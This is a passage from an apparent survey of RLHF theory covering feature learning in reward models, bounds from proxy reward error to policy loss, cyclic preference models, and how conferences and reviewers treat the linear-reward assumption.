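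A neuron starts with a random direction w_j, whose overlap w_j·θ* with the true direction θ* is typically about 1/√d, or 1/64 for d = 4,096. How quickly the overlap grows depends on f. One example is f(z) = 6z² − z⁴ − 3, which has two peaks of height 6 at z = ±1.73 and equals −3 at z = 0.

This function is the negative of the fourth *Hermite polynomial*. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated when z is normally distributed. The *information exponent* of f is the lowest degree, starting from 1, of any Hermite polynomial that correlates with f. Here it is 4, so when the overlap m is small, the average gradient that turns the neuron towards θ* is proportional to m³, which is about 1/260,000 in this example.

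The square of the reward is much more useful because f² correlates with z² − 1. A neuron trained on f² would receive a pull proportional to m, or 1/64. The *generative exponent* is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the reward can reach, and here it is 2.

The exponential weights bring in the square automatically, because

$$y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+\frac{y^2}{\beta_1}+\frac{y^3}{2\beta_1^2}+\cdots$$

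Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons then align with the hidden direction. For this f, a clear overlap takes about β₁²d samples, and an overlap of 1 − ε takes about β₁²d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. If the exponent were 4 instead of 2, the number of samples needed for a clear overlap would scale with d³, which is 69 billion for d = 4,096.

A linear model with fixed features could represent the same reward if φ included all products of four inputs. There are about 12 trillion of these products, so at the linear √(d/n) rate, the model would need more than 12 trillion samples to learn their weights. Avoiding this requirement is the clearest advantage of feature learning in any of these theories.

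The useful term y²/β₁ weakens as the temperature β₁ rises. An earlier analysis needed a temperature that grew with d, which would make the weights nearly equal. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant temperature above some threshold is enough. They say the threshold exists because a very low temperature would make the network concentrate on a few misleading samples with high rewards. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't show that lower temperatures fail. It shows only that the signal is nonzero when β₁ is large, and at lower temperatures the terms of the series could cancel.

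It is unclear how much of this applies to human comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, so weighting it by any function of the outcome just rescales the label and can't produce a square. The logistic function might serve the same purpose, since a response's chance of beating a random opponent is a nonlinear function of its reward. But developers can't tune that function the way they can β₁, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

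### From proxy error to policy loss

A small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee a good policy, so Higuchi and colleagues measure the true reward of the policy that the learned reward produces at temperature β₂. They compare it with that of the best policy at a target temperature β*.

Part of the difference comes from the temperatures. If the peaks of f are quadratic, a policy at a low temperature β falls short of the maximum reward by about β/2, so using β₂ instead of β* changes the reward by about half the difference between them. A second part comes from a restriction on where the policy can go. The third part, which depends on learning, satisfies

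$$\text{loss from learning}\;\le\;\frac{2MD}{\beta_2}\;\min_c\|\hat r-r^*-c\| .$$

M is the largest magnitude of the true reward in the allowed region, and the last factor is the root-mean-square error on the weighted training distribution. The constant c appears because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the policy.

The proof gradually changes the reward from the true one to the learned one and tracks the resulting policy. At each point, the policy's true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the error, divided by β₂. The factor D converts errors on the policies along this path into errors on the training distribution, as coverage does in linear theory.

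For quadratic peaks, the bound on the loss from learning is proportional to

$$D\Big[\beta_2^{-1.75}\Big(\frac1N+\varepsilon\Big)+\beta_2^{-1.375}\,(\delta\,T_2)^{-1/4}\Big],$$

where T₂ is the number of samples in the second stage, ε is the remaining error in the directions and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. Even with D held constant, halving β₂ takes about 45 times as many samples to keep the last term the same. Lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to a low-temperature target but makes learning errors more costly, so the best choice of β₂ depends on how much data there is. Higuchi and colleagues suggest using the target temperature if the learning bound at that temperature is acceptable, and otherwise choosing the best temperature at which it is.

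They also analyse weights that come from a frozen proxy reward instead of the true labels. This multiplies the number of samples needed by a factor that can grow like a power of 1/β₂. The exponent depends on d_S, the dimension of the space spanned by θ* and all the neurons' directions. If d_S is 10, halving β₂ can take 16,384 times as many samples instead of 45. Since the theorem guarantees only that a fraction of the neurons align with θ*, d_S could be much larger than 10.

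Higuchi and colleagues see this as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimization. The link from proxy error to policy loss is convincing, but a large upper bound doesn't show that the loss itself is large. In the version they analyse, the proxy is also a network whose output weights are still random, so it isn't much like a trained reward model. The factor D depends on the learned reward and can grow exponentially as β₂ falls unless the errors shrink at the same time. The analysis also requires the policy to stay within a fixed distance in the directions the network uses. This keeps the polynomials from growing too large, but it excludes the distant responses on which a learned reward is most likely to be badly wrong.

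The setting is also much simpler than a language model in other ways. The inputs are Gaussian, the network has two layers, the reward depends on one direction, and the learner sees noisy rewards. Higuchi and colleagues mention other input distributions and several hidden directions as future work. The result is best read as proof that feature learning can make a very large difference. It gives little indication of how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

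### Low test error with a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes no particular form for the reward. It proves that a sufficiently low test error in the reward model guarantees low regret for the resulting policy. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. A similar problem remains when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

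A small example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose one response to a prompt has a true reward of 0 and all the others have a reward of 1. The learned reward is correct for every response except the bad one, which it scores as 2. If the bad response makes up 0.01% of the test data, the average error is only 0.0002. Yet a greedy policy always chooses the bad response and loses 1 unit of true reward. If the reference policy matches the test data, a KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 still chooses the bad response 69% of the time.

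If every response makes up at least a share q of the test data, the regret is at most the average error divided by q. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest response is. For free text, q is so small that no realistic test could confirm that the error is low enough.

A linear reward with few features reduces this problem, because a wrong weight that raises the score of a rare response usually changes the scores of common ones too. If the data covered every feature direction well, a test would reveal the mistake. The failure in the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues occurs because the data lack this coverage.

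### Preferences without a single reward

All of these theories still give each response a single score, so none of them can represent preferences that form a cycle. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, keep fixed features but score pairs of responses. In its logistic form, their model is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\varphi(A)^\top\Theta\,\varphi(B)\big),\qquad \Theta^\top=-\Theta .$$

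The condition on the matrix Θ makes it *skew-symmetric*, so swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score and the two probabilities add up to 1.

Two features are enough to produce a preference cycle. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are −0.8 and 0.8, the score of each pair is 0.8 times the sine of the angle between the responses, or about 0.69. So each response beats the next with probability 2/3, as in the example of Dong and colleagues.

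The linear reward model is a special case. If every response has a constant feature of 1, and the corresponding row and column of Θ contain the weights θ with opposite signs, the score is the usual difference between two rewards. The general model is still linear in its unknowns, the entries of Θ, so fitting it is logistic regression on products of features. With 4,096 features, Θ has about 8.4 million independent entries, but Lee and colleagues reduce this number considerably by assuming that Θ has low rank.

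When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, so the goal has to change. Lee and colleagues compare each policy with the strongest opponent against it, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They prove that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. The proof uses only the skew-symmetry of Θ and the strong convexity of the penalty, so fast learning doesn't require a KL penalty.

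With good feature coverage, a learner that always plays its current best policy has a total regret over T rounds bounded by the smaller of d⁴(log T)²/β and d²√T, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, the second bound is below T only after about 280 trillion rounds. According to the conference abstract, another method, which explores first and then commits to a policy, has a bound with no polynomial factors in d. A longer abstract by Lee and colleagues limits this improvement to well-conditioned sets of responses and includes a factor that depends on the set.

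The features can also be learned. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model in which a network produces an embedding of each response. A matrix with a fixed form combines two embeddings, and a separate component sets the matrix's scale for each prompt. The model can represent cyclic preferences and adapt its features to the data, but Lee and colleagues' guarantees don't apply to it because they require fixed features.

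## How authors and reviewers treat the assumption

Nobody seems to have measured how close human preferences are to linear, so authors who assume a linear reward have to justify it in other ways. Some cite earlier papers that made the same assumption, some point to the last layer of a reward model, and some say only that they are simplifying. The conferences and journals that publish this work have rules about strong assumptions but leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

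### What authors write

Li and colleagues justify the linear reward assumption by pointing to its common use. In their introduction they call it "standard" and cite a 2020 paper by Jin et al., which is about reinforcement learning in general and involves no human comparisons. Where they define the reward, they call the assumption "widely used" and cite Xiong et al. and Zhu and colleagues, the latter of whom held the features fixed to keep their analysis simple. These citations show that theorists find the assumption useful, but they aren't evidence that people's preferences are linear.

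The word "standard" also covers conditions of very different strength. Li and colleagues introduce bounded features and realizability together as "standard regularity assumptions". Bounded features are a technical condition that most current networks meet, whereas realizability is a claim about what people want. They use nearly the same words for the condition that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be independent, so a model with 4,096 features could have no more than 4,096 possible responses to a prompt. (The same assumption allows up to d² responses, which can't be right.)

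Li and colleagues reject other parts of the earlier theory, including its data coverage requirements, but keep its linear reward.

In an unusually direct impact statement after the conclusion, they also warn that their bounds may miss risks when human preferences are complex and nonlinear. Applying the bounds to safety-critical work without allowing for misspecification could lead to "an underestimation of alignment errors".

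The earlier example of detailed and brief answers illustrates how large the underestimate could be. Li and colleagues take the true rewards as known and set β = 1. With a uniform reference policy and without the product feature ab, the best log-linear policy gives the detailed answer 69% of the time on every prompt. Its penalised reward is 0.078, while the best possible policy gets 0.434. The shortfall of about 0.36 remains however many prompts the developer collects, but someone who wrongly assumed the reward was linear would calculate a bound that shrinks to zero.

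The warning is easy to miss. Just before it, Li and colleagues conclude, without mentioning linearity, that their results "theoretically confirm" that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. They don't hide the assumption, since their abstract names the linear reward model, but readers are most likely to repeat the conclusion that omits it.

Ge and colleagues present linearity as part of what makes their problem interesting. In their abstract, they report that Bradley-Terry fitting and its generalisations fail basic axioms, then describe the linear structure as a key innovation from the standpoint of social choice. In their talk slides, they state the linearity assumption in a single line.

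This is quite reasonable for social choice theorists, because linearity rules out many voting rules that would otherwise satisfy the axioms, which makes the problem new. But a reader who trains reward models could easily think the first statement also applies to neural networks.

Hollender and Kraiczy disclose the assumption in their abstract, so readers learn about it before the results. They describe linear principles as "a simplifying assumption", which they base on the linear representation hypothesis, and as "a useful first-order approximation". The second description normally implies that the error is small in some range, which nobody has checked here.

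Nika and colleagues are among the few authors in this literature who try to quantify the error from a misspecified reward model. Their proof has a gap, but readers can at least see from the misspecification term that collecting more comparisons will not remove every error.

Authors who drop linearity tend to describe it as unrealistic. Verma and colleagues motivate *Neural Dueling Bandits* by noting that rewards can be complex and nonlinear in applications such as online recommendation and web search. This is a fair objection to rewards that are linear in the raw inputs, but a weaker one to rewards that are linear in learned features, and their own proof turns the reward into a linear one.

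### What conferences and journals ask for

Much of this theory appears at three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

Since at least 2022, NeurIPS has asked authors to point out strong assumptions and discuss how robust their results are when those assumptions fail. One of its examples is "model well-specification", another name for realizability. The request therefore covers the assumption that the true reward is linear in the features.

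NeurIPS kept this wording in its 2026 checklist, where it also asks authors to list every assumption in the theorem statement or refer to it there, and to make claims that match how far they can expect the results to generalise. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, but a paper can still be accepted if its authors answer "no" to a question.

The impact statement by Li and colleagues meets part of this standard. They identify how the assumption might fail and what could follow, but they don't estimate the size of the error. A misspecification term with a correct proof would come closer to what NeurIPS asks for.

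NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 guidelines for theory papers to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and "standard norms of the existing literature". Under this rule, Li and colleagues' appeal to custom is a legitimate defence. The rule is useful because theorists who share assumptions can compare their bounds directly. But it also makes an assumption easier to defend as more papers use it, whether or not anyone has tested it.

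NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments. So a reviewer who rejected a linear theorem only because the paper had no experiments on neural networks would violate the guidelines. The reviewer could reasonably ask the authors to limit the claims in their abstract to linear rewards.

NeurIPS sets a higher bar for papers whose main contribution is a negative result, because the result has to be surprising. Its example of an unsurprising result is that a linear classifier can't separate a nonlinear decision boundary. A linear reward can rank three candidates on a line in only two orders, but this probably isn't surprising enough either. The failure of Pareto optimality that Ge and colleagues prove is more surprising, because in their setting some linear reward always satisfies the axiom.

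ICML asks reviewers whether proofs rest on "reasonable assumptions" but doesn't define "reasonable". It also counts removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem as a form of originality. This gives theorists a reason to work on nonlinear rewards even if the new bounds are much weaker than those for linear rewards. Like NeurIPS, ICML says reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations.

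ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide gives reviewers four main questions, none of which mentions assumptions. The closest is whether the paper supports its claims, including whether its theoretical results are correct. Reviewers can request further experiments if they are limited in scope and help validate results already in the paper.

The most important question in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. Each reviewer must answer it explicitly and explain the answer. If the evidence falls short, the authors can provide more or reduce their claims.

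When a paper assumes a linear reward, narrowing its claims is often better than adding an experiment. An experiment with a neural network can show that a method still works when the reward isn't linear, but it can't extend the theorem to that case. Changing "RLHF generalises" to "RLHF generalises when the reward is linear in fixed features" makes the statement true without any new work.

None of these rules requires theorists to show that an assumption is approximately true. That may be reasonable for any single paper, since a theorist isn't necessarily the right person to run a large study of human preferences. But it means a whole literature can pass review without anyone doing that study.

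### Two reviews that ICLR recommends as models

ICLR's guide reprints two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing. Neither is about RLHF, but both reviewers comment on assumptions very similar to the ones at issue here.

In the first, the reviewer recommends rejecting a paper on *temporal-difference learning*, a method that estimates long-term reward from the differences between successive predictions. The authors claimed that the problem they address is most serious for nonlinear models, but part of their analysis covered only the linear case. The reviewer points out this mismatch and also complains that the relevant section is at first unclear about assuming linearity.

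The reviewer doesn't object to linear models as such, and even asks for missing linear-model results on one of the tasks. The reviewer gives four reasons for rejection: the paper doesn't justify its algorithm well, it doesn't demonstrate the problem, its experiments are confusing, and its writing is imprecise. The reviewer cites the mismatch between the paper's nonlinear claims and its linear analysis as one piece of evidence for these criticisms.

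The second review leans towards acceptance. The paper proposes a way to train a policy together with a *value function*, which predicts future reward. The reviewer notices that one proof seems to assume realizability, meaning that the class of functions contains the true value function, although the authors never say so. The reviewer warns that this assumption could be almost as restrictive as giving every state its own value, but offers to raise the score if the authors clarify the theory and experiments.

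In both cases the reviewer objects to a gap between what the authors assume and what they tell the reader. By that standard, a linear reward is much easier to defend if the authors state it in both the abstract and the conclusion. ICLR chose these reviews for their quality, so they may not be typical.

### What an acceptance shows

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Ge and colleagues as a spotlight in 2024, and ICLR accepted the paper by Hollender and Kraiczy as a poster in 2026. Both abstracts mention linearity, so the reviewers presumably knew about the assumption, and it did not prevent acceptance. The decisions don't show whether the reviewers regarded it as normal or as a serious weakness that the rest of the paper outweighed. ICLR also accepted *Neural Dueling Bandits*, which avoids the assumption, in 2025.

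Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the proofs are correct. NeurIPS expects reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. The proof by Ge and colleagues contains a small error, which Nasipuri and colleagues later described. Hollender and Kraiczy added a condition on the lengths of feature differences in a later revision. Neither correction concerned whether rewards are linear.

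The reviews themselves would be better evidence, but the published ones are a biased sample. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but authors have two weeks to decide whether to make a rejected paper public. ICML also publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

For example, suppose authors submit 100 papers with linear rewards and reviewers object to the assumption in 40 of them. If the conference accepts 10% of those 40 papers and 30% of the other 60, it accepts 4 papers that drew the objection and 18 that didn't. Someone who read only the reviews of accepted papers would find the objection in 4 of the 22, or 18%, although reviewers raised it for 40% of all the submissions.

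ICLR is a better place to look because it also publishes reviews of rejected papers. The sample rejection above cites reviewers' criticisms of a paper that ICLR rejected in 2018.

The venue rules, the two sample reviews and these acceptances contain no reviewer's opinion of a linear reward model, so they can't show how often reviewers object to one. To find out, someone would have to take a defined set of submissions and record whether each reviewer accepted linearity as standard, called it a minor weakness, asked for nonlinear experiments or gave it as a reason for rejection. They would also need to record the authors' replies and the final decisions. If reviewers often drop the objection after the authors narrow a claim, the problem is mostly wording. If they drop it only after seeing a nonlinear experiment, they probably doubt that the results carry over.

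### How far to trust a single review

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) estimated that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions in reviews were misinformed. They counted a weakness as misinformed if it was incorrect or rested on an incorrect premise, and a question as misinformed if the reviewed paper already answered it.

The estimates come from 657 comments on 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. Fifteen graduate students in AI spent a total of 244 hours judging the comments. Each group of three chose eight papers that suited its members' interests, so the papers were not a random sample. The study also did not focus on theory papers. Reviewers may make more mistakes on papers with long proofs, or fewer if conferences assign those papers to specialists.

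If the same rate applied to reviews of linear theory and errors were independent, a review listing three weaknesses would have a 39% chance of including at least one that was misinformed. That is a good reason not to treat one hostile review as proof that a paper is flawed. But about 85% of the weaknesses in the study were not misinformed, so the error rate doesn't justify dismissing a particular objection without checking it.

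Ryu and colleagues' method is more useful here than their percentages. Annotators often disagreed about weaknesses that mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated one. So the researchers used a language model to break each argument into its explicit and implicit premises, and had the students judge each premise separately.

Suppose a reviewer writes that Ge and colleagues assume voters with linear rewards, that real people are more complicated, and that the theorem therefore doesn't show that Bradley-Terry fitting violates Pareto optimality in general. Both stated premises are plausible, but the argument also needs an unstated one, that allowing more kinds of voters could make the method satisfy Pareto optimality. That is false, because the axiom has to hold for linear voters too. The objection would therefore count as misinformed, even though nothing the reviewer wrote about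 the assumptions was wrong.

A similar objection about the learner would be sound, because the theorem covers only linear rewards on fixed features.

A reviewer might ask Zhu and colleagues what happens if the reward isn't linear in its parameters, without knowing that their appendix gives a bound for that case. This is an easy mistake to make because NeurIPS and ICLR don't require reviewers to read supplementary material. Authors can make it less likely by mentioning the nonlinear result in the main text.

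A reviewer who writes "the authors assume a linear reward" is correct about any paper that does so, but it is harder to decide how much the assumption should count against the paper. Ryu and colleagues did not set out to measure whether reviewers give correct points like this one the right weight.

### When linearity is a limitation

The answer depends on what the authors claim. The same assumption can be harmless in one theorem and decisive in another.

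| Claim | Against calling linearity a limitation | For calling it one |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee holds for linear rewards | The condition is part of the claim | Readers may not realise that the features must be fixed too |
| No method can beat a certain error rate | A larger class of rewards can't make the problem easier | A class that excludes some linear rewards might be easier |
| A particular learner fails | Linear voters make the result stronger | A learner that trains its features might succeed |
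| A new method works well | Experiments can test it on neural networks | The guarantee doesn't cover those experiments |
| A theorem explains why RLHF works | A simple model can identify a real mechanism | The explanation may disappear when preferences are nonlinear |
| A theorem shows that a system is safe | It can support safety if someone measures the misspecification | Misspecification can make the real error larger than the bound |

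The first claim is the easiest to defend because it is conditional. "If the reward is linear, then the error shrinks like √(d/n)" remains true even if no one has linear preferences. A reviewer can find the result uninteresting, but the assumption doesn't make it wrong. This defence no longer works if the authors state the error rate without the condition that the reward is linear.

When a paper proposes a new method, reviewers are usually right to ask for experiments with nonlinear reward models. Shen and colleagues, for instance, present their linear approximation as a heuristic, so their experiments are the main reason to use the method. For such a paper, whether the method beats simpler ones matters more than whether its assumptions hold exactly.

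Explanations are harder to judge. Razin and colleagues assumed fixed features and derived a prediction about paraphrases that held up in fully trained models, which is evidence that the mechanism is real. Li and colleagues also present their theorem as evidence for why RLHF generalises, but their simulations keep the linear reward, so they don't show whether the same mechanism operates in a language model. A reviewer could reasonably ask for an experiment with a nonlinear reward, or for a more modest claim.

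The case for calling linearity a limitation is strongest when someone uses a guarantee to argue that a system is safe. If the guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, a developer may deploy a policy whose errors exceed the bound, whereas an impossibility result that doesn't carry over may lead the developer to waste effort on a problem that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues warn about relying on a guarantee that doesn't carry over, and their warning would be more effective in the abstract, next to the bound.
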